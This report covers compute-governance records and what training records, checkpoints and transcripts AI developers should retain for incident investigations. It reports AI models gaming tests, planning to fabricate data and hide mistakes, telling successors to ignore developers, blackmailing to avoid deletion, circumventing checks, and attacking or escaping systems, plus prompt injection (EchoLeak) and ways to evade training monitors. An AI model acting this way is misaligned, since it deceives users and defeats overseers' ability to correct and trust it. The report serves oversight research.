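Training can be disguised, but this seems to take much more computation. The 43% in the table comes from a test in which the evader had studied how an earlier version of the classifier worked. When Rahman and Tajdari spread the disguised training over several chips, their classifier still detected at least 99.6% of it. Kimpson and colleagues found that, in small-scale training, the only disguise that defeated their detector required 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result. If that held for the example run, the disguised run would take between 8.5 and 16 million chip-hours instead of 4.4 million.

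Whoever controls the chips' software can forge the readings from the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used. Their method therefore suits a cloud company checking a customer. A regulator checking a company that owns its chips would need protected hardware or a separate power meter. Kimpson and colleagues' meter would meet that need, but no one should rely on it until it has been tested at a real facility. The meter identifies training by its rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can also trigger it.

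*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training may become harder to distinguish from inference (running a finished model). Reinforcement learning already combines the two. For now, an operator can reasonably use telemetry to decide which customers to question, but not as grounds for accusing them.

### Attempts to make the records compulsory

California came closest to requiring these records. SB 1047, which the state's legislature passed in August 2024, covered clusters that could perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits a second. Its duties would have applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model above the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The operator would have had to:

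- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses and times from which the customer used the cluster
- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request
- be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, enacted a year later, puts its duties on developers and has no equivalent clauses for cluster operators.

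At the federal level, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report the existence and location of clusters above the same size. It also told the Department of Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required these customer reports. US cloud companies would also have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and keep the identity records for two years after an account was closed or last used. In September 2024, the department proposed quarterly reports on large clusters and training runs.

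Rahman and Tajdari note that the order ended in January 2025. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order from 2021, so they could in principle have gone ahead, but neither proposal appears to have become a final rule. American operators therefore seem to keep these records mainly for their own purposes or because a contract requires it.

None of these measures would have covered the example run, even if all had taken effect. Its 2,048 chips have a combined peak of about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, a fiftieth of the cluster threshold, and its total computation is a sixteenth of 10²⁶ operations. An operator who wants records of runs this size has to require them in the access policy.

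### Privacy, trade secrets and splitting

Records of identity and access can reveal when people work, where they log in from and what projects they belong to. Heim and colleagues argue that the customers who matter are few and mostly companies, while privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. This argument works well for a cloud company with a few very large customers, but much less well for a university, whose job records concern named students. Slurm increases the privacy risk by letting every user see all accounting information by default. Most operators should probably restrict users to their own job records, which takes a single setting.

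Companies worry instead that a rival could learn a lot from the size and timing of a training run, and some cloud companies compete with their customers. Rahman and Tajdari say their counters preserve privacy because the counters don't read code or data. But they also cite research in which the magnetic field around a chip's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. Readings taken once a second contain far less detail, but they may not be harmless.

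Heim and colleagues would leave detailed records with the cloud company, which would give them to a government only under legal authority. This limits how often governments see the records, but it may not reassure customers abroad. In 2022, according to the same paper, the US government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 40,000 accounts. A more technical answer is confidential computing, in which protected hardware lets a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest. Shavit would go further and have chips log fingerprints of the weights.

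A developer could also avoid attention by dividing its work between providers. If the example run spent 30 days with each of three cloud companies, each would record about 1.5 million chip-hours. Even at the chips' peak rate, that is 5.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so no company would have reason to suspect a run above 10²⁵ unless the three combined their records.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer can compute as well as the customer's total computation, since each of the three providers would still see 2,048 chips working at once. They also argue that splitting a run across providers is impractical if the threshold is just above the largest existing models. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to keep the computation at each one below the threshold.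 But a developer whose run was only 50% over the threshold would need two.

The more reliable remedy is for providers to compare their records of large customers. That could conflict with competition law, so Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what cloud companies may share.

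## Choosing which training records to keep

A cluster operator's job records can show that a team used 2,048 chips for 90 days, but only the developer's own files can show what the model learned and what it learned from. No developer can keep all of those files, and engineers left to choose will mostly keep the ones that help them debug the next crash. A better method is to list the questions a reviewer is likely to ask and keep the records needed to answer them.

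### From questions to records

Suppose the example model finishes its 90 days of pretraining and then spends 20 days in reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Each task runs in an environment, an isolated computer system where the model can read files and run commands. A grader, either a program or another model, scores the result. A month after release, users notice that the model sometimes makes a failing test pass by editing the test instead of fixing the code.

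| Reviewer's question | Records that answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the behaviour appear suddenly? | Checkpoints from regular points in training, and dated agent transcripts from the days between them |
| Which reward taught it? | Agent transcripts with every score, sorted by task, and the grader's code |
| Did the team train on a forbidden dataset? | A data list with a hash of each file (a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes), and the data itself in searchable form |
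| Did graders see the model's reasoning? | The exact text that each grader received |
| Who approved a change? | A change log with the old and new values, the date, the reason and the name of the person who agreed to it |

To find out whether test-editing appeared suddenly, the reviewer can run each saved checkpoint on the same 500 tasks. If the team kept a checkpoint every two days, the reviewer might find test-editing in 1% of the tasks on day 8 of reinforcement learning and 12% on day 10. Transcripts from those days could narrow the date further, and the change log might show that the team switched to a new grader on day 9.

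The new grader is now a suspect. For each task, the reviewer can use the old scores to work out:

score gap = average score of attempts with the behaviour − average score of attempts without it

When attempts that show a behaviour score higher on average than attempts that don't, training tends to make the behaviour more common. The comparison has to stay within one kind of task. Suppose honest attempts average 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones, while attempts that cheat by editing the test average 0.6 and occur only on hard tasks. If there are five honest attempts at easy tasks for every two at hard ones, honest attempts average 0.7 overall, so cheating appears to score worse. On the hard tasks alone, cheating scores three times as high as honest work. OpenAI's staff made this kind of comparison when they traced the spread of the word "goblin".

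A list of dataset names isn't enough to show whether the team used forbidden data, because someone may have changed a file without renaming it. Hashes let a reviewer detect such a change, but not forbidden text that someone copied into a permitted file before the team computed the hash, so the reviewer also needs to search the text.

The question about graders concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Developers read it to catch bad plans. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. A grader that accidentally receives the reasoning could have the same effect, and anyone who later relied on the reasoning to monitor the model would have false confidence. The team's design document shows only what the grader was supposed to receive.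 A bug could have sent it the reasoning anyway, so the team has to save the grader's actual input.

### What makes a record usable

A transcript with no date, model version or score can show that something happened, but seldom why. Every record should have the name of the training run and the checkpoint it belongs to, so that a reviewer can put records from different systems side by side. Beyond that, these details matter most:

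- **Code version.** The identifier of the code that actually ran, plus any edits that an engineer made on the cluster and never submitted to the shared repository.
- **Settings.** The full set at every restart, since the example run restarts more than a hundred times and any restart can bring a change.
- **Data order.** Which examples the model saw at which step. Without it, a reviewer can't tell whether a strange dataset came before or after a strange behaviour.
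- **Seeds.** A seed is useful only together with the code and settings, because the same seed can produce a different order in a different program.
- **Grader version.** If the grader is a language model, this includes the model's exact version and the instructions it received.
- **Timestamps for each action.** A single time for a whole episode is not enough to match one command with one entry in a network log.
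- **Environment image.** A saved copy of the operating system, software and files that the agent started with.

The team also needs to keep the original text of long episodes. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that runs an agent often replaces the older part of a long episode with a summary, usually written by the model itself. This is called context compaction. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents* advises investigators to ask what compaction has destroyed. If the team keeps only the text still in the model's context at the end, the original text of the early part is lost.

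The summaries can be evidence too. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, describes summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol that contained instructions to hide mistakes in the next stretch of work. In one summary, an agent that had failed to find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Someone who saw only the finished answer would have seen plausible numbers without the plan to invent them.

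OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored in that model's training, and in 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra. The fall is encouraging, although the figures include only what the monitoring caught. If a team saves suspicious episodes and deletes records of ordinary work, nobody can later calculate such rates or compare attempts that cheated with attempts that didn't.

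### What investigators have asked for

Developers don't have to guess at all of this, because researchers who study AI incidents have begun to publish what they need.

Ezell and colleagues consider agents already in use and treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. *System factors* are choices in training and design, such as a badly chosen reward. *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as a web page containing malicious instructions. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did, though the term isn't meant to imply a human-like mind.

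The paper then matches each kind of cause to the evidence that can help identify it. Activity logs should record an agent's reasoning and actions, which can help identify all three kinds of cause. System documentation and change logs can help identify system factors. Information about tools, such as a browser or a payment account, can help identify contextual factors. It should include the tool's state before, during and after the agent used it, because a screenshot of an empty shopping basket, for example, is not much use without a record of what the basket held earlier.

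Public accounts of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, leave out much of what is needed to explain it. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data without the user doing anything. From the published advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the assistant's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out, and the change log to judge Microsoft's repair.

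The 2026 post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* addresses this uncertainty about why a model did something and argues for a field of "model forensics". It calls a bad action misalignment if the system knew that the action went against the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not. The distinction affects the remedy, because a filter that blocks destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, but a model that was deliberately undermining oversight would get round the filter.

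The post lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of trials when it faced deletion. The prompt included an instruction to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

Such experiments require investigators to put the model back into the same situation and change one thing. The post recommends that developers keep, at a minimum, the message history and snapshots of the file system. These won't always be enough, because the agent may have used live websites that have since changed. The post suggests that another language model could imitate the missing responses. That might work for a search page, but investigators would have trouble knowing whether the imitation was close enough to trust.

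One of the post's own investigations shows how a restored environment lets investigators test why a model misbehaved. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had to add an automatic error check to existing code. The code was already full of errors, so the check blocked the model from saving its work. In 13% of attempts, the model worked around the check, against its instructions. When the investigators reduced the number of errors, the workarounds became rarer, as expected if the model was trying to avoid fixing them. The investigators also let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It did not choose a narrower review after cheating, so they found no substantial evidence of a cover-up, though they say the test itself might have failed.

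*Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same approach, provides six environments for practising such investigations. Nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, so the paper relies on several independent experiments pointing to the same answer. This standard is reasonable, but it multiplies the number of times investigators must be able to recreate the situation in which the model acted.

METR published a longer list on 28 July 2026, in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. METR asks about training, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or use the original environments, and interview staff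 to answer these questions. They would also need to search the training data with classifiers, for instance to count similar incidents during training. For the most thorough work, METR would like ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the behaviour changes.

| Evidence | Ezell and colleagues | Model forensics | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it | Message history | Complete transcripts, or environments to reconstruct the incident |
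| Surroundings | State of each tool before, during and after use | File-system snapshots | The original environments, if transcripts aren't enough |
| A model to run | For incidents severe enough to justify it | Needed for every replay | Every model involved |
| Training | Documentation and change logs | Not among the minimum records | Searchable training data, and ablations if possible |

Ezell and colleagues and METR disagree most about training records. Ezell and colleagues would mostly give investigators documents about training, while METR wants the data itself. Documents can suggest questions. Knowing that a developer used human feedback, for example, might prompt an investigator to ask whether the feedback was biased. For the test-editing model, documentation could show that the developer introduced a new grader on day 9, but the reviewer would need the scored transcripts to see that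 the grader gave cheating higher scores. Replay can show what triggers the habit today, but not which of thousands of environments taught it.

A developer choosing what to keep should plan for METR's list. It can decide later who may see a record, and under what conditions, but it can't recreate a transcript it has deleted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR went further in October 2026, saying that outside researchers studying unreleased models should ideally have employee-like access to the code and infrastructure, including training code. A developer can only give researchers that access for an old incident if the old code still exists and still runs.

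The lists also differ on how far to trust a model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Model forensics relies on written reasoning for an initial hypothesis about what happened, which it then tests by experiment. AI Investigations treats anything an agent states about itself as an artefact, not testimony.

A case at Anthropic supports keeping the original reasoning as well as the model. In January 2026, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer during a misconfigured security test. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports the company's finding that about 1% of the model's reasoning blocks raised the possibility that the target belonged to an unrelated third party, and that these blocks were clustered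 around one point in the run. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it answered 79% of the time that the target had been built for the exercise, and 21% of the time that it was a real machine but part of the exercise. It never answered that the victim was probably an outsider. An investigator with the saved weights but no transcript would not have known that the model had raised that possibility during the run.

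Weights are also of little use if nobody is allowed to run them. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and blocked research access to it. This protected the public, but it also prevented investigators from prompting the model.

### Findings that depended on old records

The best recent evidence that these records are useful comes from Anthropic's own training, as described in ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese report on a post by the company. In February 2026, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking, or scoring well by an unintended trick, in the reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, and rolled back three days of training. To do that, a team needs the full training state from before the problem started.

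In April, the company stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and reviewed them. More than 10% had problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks or wrong settings. Staff then picked 80 real environments where models had cheated or could cheat, and deliberately trained a model on them. In simulations, this model tried to escape its isolated system, attack other computers and change its own reward. The same model did nothing comparable before this training, and neither did Anthropic's released models.

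The experiment is persuasive because it compares the model with an earlier version of itself, which Anthropic could do only because it still had that version and the original environments. It shows that a model can learn dangerous habits by training on many faulty environments, but not that such environments caused the company's real incidents, since the experiment used a much higher concentration of them than ordinary training does. Anthropic doesn't claim that reward hacking is the only cause. The account of the experiment also comes from Anthropic itself.

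Negative findings also depend on records. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model from the Astra family had inserted instructions unrelated to its task. One included an instruction for the next instance to ignore the developer's messages. The incident happened on 18 July 2026, and OpenAI discovered it on 9 August. OpenAI saw no obvious reward that would explain it, and staff could look for one only because the scores were still available three weeks later.

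Another OpenAI report describes models in separate training runs that exchanged notes through an internal package service and used what they read to improve their answers. Any one transcript might have looked like the work of an unusually good agent. To understand what happened, a reviewer would need transcripts from the other runs and the service's log, all with timestamps precise enough to show who wrote a note and who read it. A team that keeps a full record of only its most important run could miss the exchange.

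Sometimes the record of changes matters more than any transcript. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had caused harm in combination. A log of only the change someone thought was risky would not have helped. OpenAI could not be certain of its explanation, and it would have had to test the changes in different combinations to separate their effects.

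### Open checkpoints and public logbooks

Outsiders can rarely check findings like these, but some groups have published the records of smaller models. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman and colleagues released 16 language models with up to 12 billion parameters, 154 checkpoints of each, and the order in which the models saw their data. They found that whether a model saw a text early or late in training made little difference to how likely it was to memorise it. They also went back to late checkpoints, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining data, and continued training, which reduced the models' measured gender bias. This is a small example of the data experiments METR would like to run.

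Lesci and colleagues (2024), who had not trained the models, later used Pythia's records to estimate how much training on a particular passage caused a model to memorise it. By that measure, the order of the data did matter. Raw records are worth publishing along with conclusions, because other researchers can reanalyse them with a better method.

The Allen Institute for AI, for its OLMo models, and the LLM360 project have released similar series with their data and code. The institute has also built a tool that finds word-for-word matches between OLMo's answers and its training text. A match gives an investigator somewhere to start, though it doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer.

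Meta's public logbook for OPT-175B, a language model from 2022, records the engineers' thinking, which checkpoints do not. The team restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in about two months. When training became unstable, they went back to earlier checkpoints and lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. They also tried a different optimiser for a while and then abandoned it, which the final settings file alone would not show.

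These open records mostly cover pretraining. Most of the evidence on the long agent episodes of modern reinforcement learning still comes from companies' reports about themselves.

### Can anyone read it all?

One objection to keeping more logs is that they will only overwhelm reviewers. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) partly supports this objection. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that there were over a thousand extremely long transcripts from agents that had run for days. Nobody could make sense of them without relying heavily on AI tools, which were about as capable as the agents under investigation. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis, and called it "very credulous".

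False alarms make the problem worse. The post on model forensics warns that a large number of them would make its method unworkable, because each investigation takes so much labour.

But keeping fewer transcripts would not have made the important ones easier to find. Anthropic's search for break-ins suggests that the problem is often poor organisation. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which the model might have reached the internet. The search found three incidents but missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed that set only in August, while gathering material for METR. It contained the attack by Claude Opus 4.6, which had happened about seven months earlier.

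Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. People could not have done the second stage by hand, because at one minute per transcript it would have taken about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work for one person.

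This is fairly good evidence that a huge archive can be searched for something specific. It is weaker evidence that nothing else was there, because a company used its own model to look for misbehaviour by its own models, and that model could be credulous, as Wijk describes. The first stage is easier to trust because a network address is either in the transcript or not, however the agent explains it. Developers can allow more such searches by storing addresses, file changes, scores and grader versions as separate fields, which ordinary software can filter before an AI model interprets the text.

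A catalogue may be the most useful addition to a large archive. For each set of transcripts, it would list the run, model version, environment, dates, available tools, file location and whether the internet was reachable. Internet access should be measured, because in Anthropic's incidents the people who set up the tests believed there was no connection. Reviewers couldn't use a catalogue to learn why a thousand agents acted together, and current methods may not be able to explain that. But with a catalogue, Anthropic would have had a list to check before announcing that it had found three incidents.

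## Setting how much to keep and for how long

The records a reviewer needs vary greatly in size. A change log would fit on a phone, while a full set of checkpoints could fill much of a small cluster's disks. A developer should estimate the size and storage cost of each kind of record before deciding which to delete.

### The storage sums

The example model's final weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a full training state takes up 980. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of each weight and running totals. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 gigabytes for the optimiser's part of a model this size, which matches that difference.

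Each state takes 0.98 terabytes, so keeping hourly states over the 90 days of pretraining takes about 2,117 terabytes, while keeping daily states takes about 88 terabytes.

Suppose the reinforcement learning phase produces 10 million episodes that average 50,000 tokens. A token is about four bytes of text. The team could also save a snapshot of each episode's environment, at 100 megabytes each:

text: 10⁷ × 50,000 × 4 bytes = 2 terabytes

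snapshots: 10⁷ × 100 megabytes = 1 petabyte

According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, standard storage in a single region costs about $0.020 per gigabyte per month, or $240 per terabyte per year. Archive storage costs about $0.0012 per gigabyte per month, or $14.40 per terabyte per year.

| What the team keeps | Space | Standard, per year | Archive, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | 140 GB | $34 | $2 |
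| One full training state | 980 GB | $235 | $14 |
| Weights, daily | 12.6 TB | $3,000 | $180 |
| Full states, daily | 88 TB | $21,000 | $1,300 |
| Full states, hourly | 2.1 PB | $508,000 | $30,500 |
| Text of all episodes | 2 TB | $480 | $29 |
| Snapshots of all episodes | 1 PB | $240,000 | $14,400 |

The run itself costs far more than the archive. Red Hat, a software company, quotes $55 an hour for eight H100s on Amazon's cloud, or about $6.90 per chip. At that rate, the run's 4.4 million chip-hours cost about $30 million, and archiving every hourly state for a year would add 0.1%. A large customer would probably pay less, but even at $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $9 million and the archive would add about 0.3%.

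These estimates are close to the figures for a real run. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a Swiss public model with 70 billion parameters, reports that training on 15 trillion tokens took around 6 million chip-hours. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prepared training data occupied about 63 terabytes. Archiving a dataset that size so that a reviewer can search it later would cost a developer about $900 a year.

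Hardware prices are rising, however. The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, raised its prices for reserved AI chips twice in 2026, by about 15% and 20%. 404 Media's *The AI Hard Drive Shortage Is Making It More Expensive* describes archivists who can't find hard drives or must pay extremely high prices for them. An operator who has to buy disks may therefore pay more than an estimate based on Google's list prices.

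### What archive storage costs to use

Archive storage is cheap, but reading the files back is expensive. Google charges $0.05 per gigabyte to retrieve archived files, so reading back all the hourly states would cost about $100,000, more than storing them for three years. Google also bills for at least 365 days of storage for each file, even if the customer deletes it sooner. *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes* lists a slightly cheaper archive from AWS, at about $1 per terabyte per month, but retrieval takes 12 to 48 hours.

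Storing transcripts as many small files adds further charges. Uploading 10 million transcripts to Google's archive one at a time would cost $500, about 17 times the annual storage bill for the same text. Bundling a thousand transcripts into each file would cut the upload charge to 50 cents. According to its *Amazon S3* pricing page, AWS bills for an extra 40 kilobytes of data per archived file, which would add a fifth to the billed size of a 200-kilobyte transcript.

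The team can avoid most of this for $480 a year by keeping the text in standard storage. Reviewers search transcripts far more often than they load old checkpoints, and searching is much easier if nobody has to retrieve the files from an archive first.

### Keep the text, thin the rest

The team should keep all the text, since 2 terabytes cost almost nothing and nobody can recreate a lost episode exactly.

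Disk space is a stronger reason than money to keep fewer checkpoints. Berkeley Lab's *Scratch filesystem* describes a shared disk system of just over 7 petabytes, and the example run's hourly checkpoints would fill about 30% of it. Few reviewers would need them all, because 90 daily checkpoints can place a change in behaviour to within a day.

Environment snapshots fall between the two. Many episodes start from the same files, so the team can save each starting image once. If the 10 million episodes used 10,000 different images, these would take up 1 terabyte. The team then needs to save a snapshot of the final state only for episodes that look suspicious, plus a random sample for comparison. If automated checks flagged 1% of episodes and the team kept another 1% at random, the final snapshots would take up 20 terabytes instead of a petabyte.

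Somebody has to flag an episode before its snapshot is deleted, though. OpenAI took 22 days to discover the odd summaries from its Astra model, so a two-week limit would have been too short. Keeping every snapshot for 30 days in standard storage would cost the example team about $20,000 in total, which seems reasonable for the extra time to notice a problem.

### Thinning rules

A thinning rule determines which checkpoints are kept. To compare the common rules, suppose the example run processes 16 million tokens per step, where a step is one update of the weights. The run then takes about 937,500 steps, one every 8.3 seconds.

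**Even spacing** keeps one checkpoint per day or week. It is easy to automate, and easy to check because a missing file leaves an obvious gap. But changes to a run don't follow the checkpoint schedule. If the team changed the data late on day 12, the last daily checkpoint could be almost a day older than the change. Someone who wanted to continue training without the new data would have to repeat that day first, at a cost of about $340,000 for 2,048 chips.

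**Dense early, sparse later** schedules suit research on how models learn, since a model usually changes fastest at the start. One version keeps the checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which would leave the example run with only 20 checkpoints and the final one. This is a bad rule for incident reviews, which often concern late changes. The last checkpoint before the data change on day 12 would come from day 7, and there would be none between day 51 and the end of pretraining.

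**Extra copies around changes** means saving a full state just before anyone changes the data, the reward, the grader or another important setting. Archiving one more state costs $14 a year, far less than repeating a day's training. This rule misses changes that nobody logged, such as a bug that alters what a grader receives.

The best choice for the example run is to keep a full state every day and an extra one before each logged change. During reinforcement learning, when behaviors like editing tests can appear within days, the team should keep a full state every 12 hours.

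Another way to save space is to keep only the weights, which take up a seventh as much space as a full checkpoint. But *LLMTailor* (2026) warns that resuming training without the optimiser's values can cause large spikes or noisy updates, and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats those values as essential to a successful restart. If a reviewer removed suspect data and continued training from the weights alone, it would be hard to tell the effect of removing the data from the effect of the missing values.

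Engineers can also shrink the files. A differential checkpoint stores only what has changed since the previous one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts its size at 5 to 20 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. Han and colleagues explain that, to restore it, the software loads the last full checkpoint and replays every later change in order. One damaged file can therefore make all the later ones in the chain useless. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only some of the model's layers each time, and in its tests needed up to 22.6 times less storage than a differential method. *BitSnap* (2025) compresses the weights 16-fold and the optimiser's values two-fold, which would reduce the example's full state to about 430 gigabytes.

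These methods exist mainly to make crash recovery fast, with low overhead. When keeping checkpoints as evidence, a developer should prefer complete, separate ones, because they depend on less software and fewer other files. Each one costs $14 a year to store, so the savings from compression don't justify much doubt about whether the restored model behaves like the original.

The team should also store the weights and the optimiser's values as separate files, so that it can later delete the larger file without paying to retrieve the whole checkpoint from the archive and rewrite it.

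### What clusters and developers do now

According to *BitSnap*, teams typically save a checkpoint every few hundred steps. Hourly checkpoints in the example run fit that pattern, at about one every 430 steps. Coles and colleagues report that the job scripts on the Swiss run also tracked the time and saved a final checkpoint shortly before each allocation expired.

A training run can save checkpoints often but keep few of them. A sample configuration from Red Hat keeps only the five most recent. With hourly saves, the remaining checkpoints would cover about the last five hours of a 90-day run.

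Even if the team turns that setting off, the cluster may delete the files. Most research clusters automatically purge their scratch storage, which consists of fast disks for temporary files. NERSC, a US government computing centre, designed its scratch disks for short-term storage of output and checkpoints. *Perlmutter Scratch* explains that purging keeps the system fast and leaves room for everyone.

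Some operators now delete files sooner. The *Filesystem Policies* of Pawsey, an Australian centre, cut the period before deletion from a month to 21 days in June 2024. *Autodeletion of Scratch Filesystem*, from New Zealand's NeSI, cut it from 120 days to 90 and allows no exclusions. The Texas Advanced Computing Center's *Scratch File System Purge Policy* forbids users from refreshing the dates on their files to avoid deletion, and Purdue RCAC's *Scratch File Purging* warns that users who do this in bulk may lose access.

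Other centres give users time to recover from a mistake. COECMS's *NCI scratch file management policy* describes a 14-day quarantine at another Australian centre. *Changes to storage policies* (2024), from MCW Research Computing at the Medical College of Wisconsin, says deleted files stay in a trash folder for 14 days. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Scratch purging policy* tells users to keep long-term data elsewhere. Berkeley Lab is the most generous, since it did not plan to start purging until mid-2026.

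The table's last column gives the earliest day each operator could permanently delete the example run's day-12 checkpoint if nobody opened or moved it.

| Operator | Period before deletion | Earliest loss |
|---|---|---|
| TACC | 10 days | Day 22 |
| Pawsey | 21 days | Day 33 |
| NERSC | 8 weeks | Day 68 |
| Purdue RCAC | 60 days on most clusters | Day 72 |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | 60 days | Day 72 |
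| MCW Research Computing | 60 days, then 14 in trash | Day 86 |
| NeSI | 90 days | Day 102 |
| NCI, as COECMS describes it | 100 days, then 14 in quarantine | Day 126 |
| Berkeley Lab | 1 year | Day 377 |

Training ends on day 110, and users notice the test-editing a month after release, which is day 140 at the earliest. Only Berkeley Lab's rule would have kept the checkpoint that long.

### What Anthropic has promised to preserve

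The clearest public promise by an AI company concerns finished models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, and keep the transcripts with a report.

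Anthropic gave four reasons for concern about retiring models: some Claude models took harmful actions in tests to avoid replacement, users can value a particular model, researchers can learn from old models, and, most speculatively, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. Only the research reason has much to do with keeping evidence, though the weights are useful to an investigator whatever the reason for keeping them.

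The promise costs little to keep, since archiving the weights of even a trillion-parameter model would cost about $29 a year at Google's rate. Keeping a model available to users costs much more, because the cost rises with every model a company serves. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired that model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, without promising to do the same for other models.

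Anthropic's promise leaves out most of what matters for safety reviews. It doesn't mention intermediate checkpoints, optimiser values, training data, logs or transcripts from training. It covers unreleased models only if they had significant internal use. The early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 that attacked a real organisation's computer might therefore not be covered, even though the released model is. Anthropic may well keep such files anyway, but it hasn't promised to here.

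The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out another weakness in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, which is that Anthropic's promise ends if the company does. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights until they are safe to release. Outsiders also can't currently tell whether Anthropic still has the weights, although cryptographic proofs could let it show that it does without handing them over.

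### A retention schedule for the example run

A retention schedule is a written rule for which records to keep, how long to keep them, and who may delete them. The schedule below assumes 20 logged changes during pretraining. "Joint approval" means a records manager and a member of the safety staff must both agree, so the training team can't delete evidence about its own work.

| Record and space | Keep until | Storage | Who may delete | What extends the period |
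|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings, code, data list, change log, notes, metrics, job records, starting images (2 TB) | 10 years after the model's retirement | Standard | Joint approval | A later model reuses the code or data |
| Transcripts with scores and grader inputs (up to 4 TB) | 5 years after retirement | Standard | Joint approval | The same behaviour appears in a later model |
| Training data (63 TB) | 5 years after retirement | Archive | Joint approval | A dispute about the data |
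| Final weights (0.14 TB) | No end date | Archive, two sites | Head of the organisation | Not needed |
| Hourly full states (165 TB at a time) | 7 days | Scratch | Clean-up script, once the daily copy is safe | Any team member or safety reviewer pauses the script |
| Daily full states from pretraining (88 TB) | 2 years after release | Archive | Joint approval | An unexplained behaviour |
| Full states before changes, and every 12 hours in reinforcement learning (59 TB) | 5 years after retirement | Archive | Joint approval | An unexplained behaviour |
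| All environment snapshots (up to 1 PB) | 30 days | Standard | Clean-up script | Someone flags the episode |
| Flagged and random snapshots (20 TB) | 2 years after release | Archive | Joint approval | An investigation of related episodes |

An incident investigation or a legal hold (a duty to stop deleting possible evidence) overrides every retention period in the table. The law may also set longer minimum periods or require earlier deletion of some data.

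The periods are a matter of judgement. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its break-ins, so keeping the bulkiest records for two years after release leaves some margin. The period for the smaller records starts when the model is retired, because people can discover a problem at any time while the model is in use.

Storing everything here except the short-lived scratch files and snapshots would cost a little under $5,000 a year at Google's rates. A second copy would double that. The staff who maintain the catalogue and approve deletions will cost much more than the storage.

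### How the schedule fails

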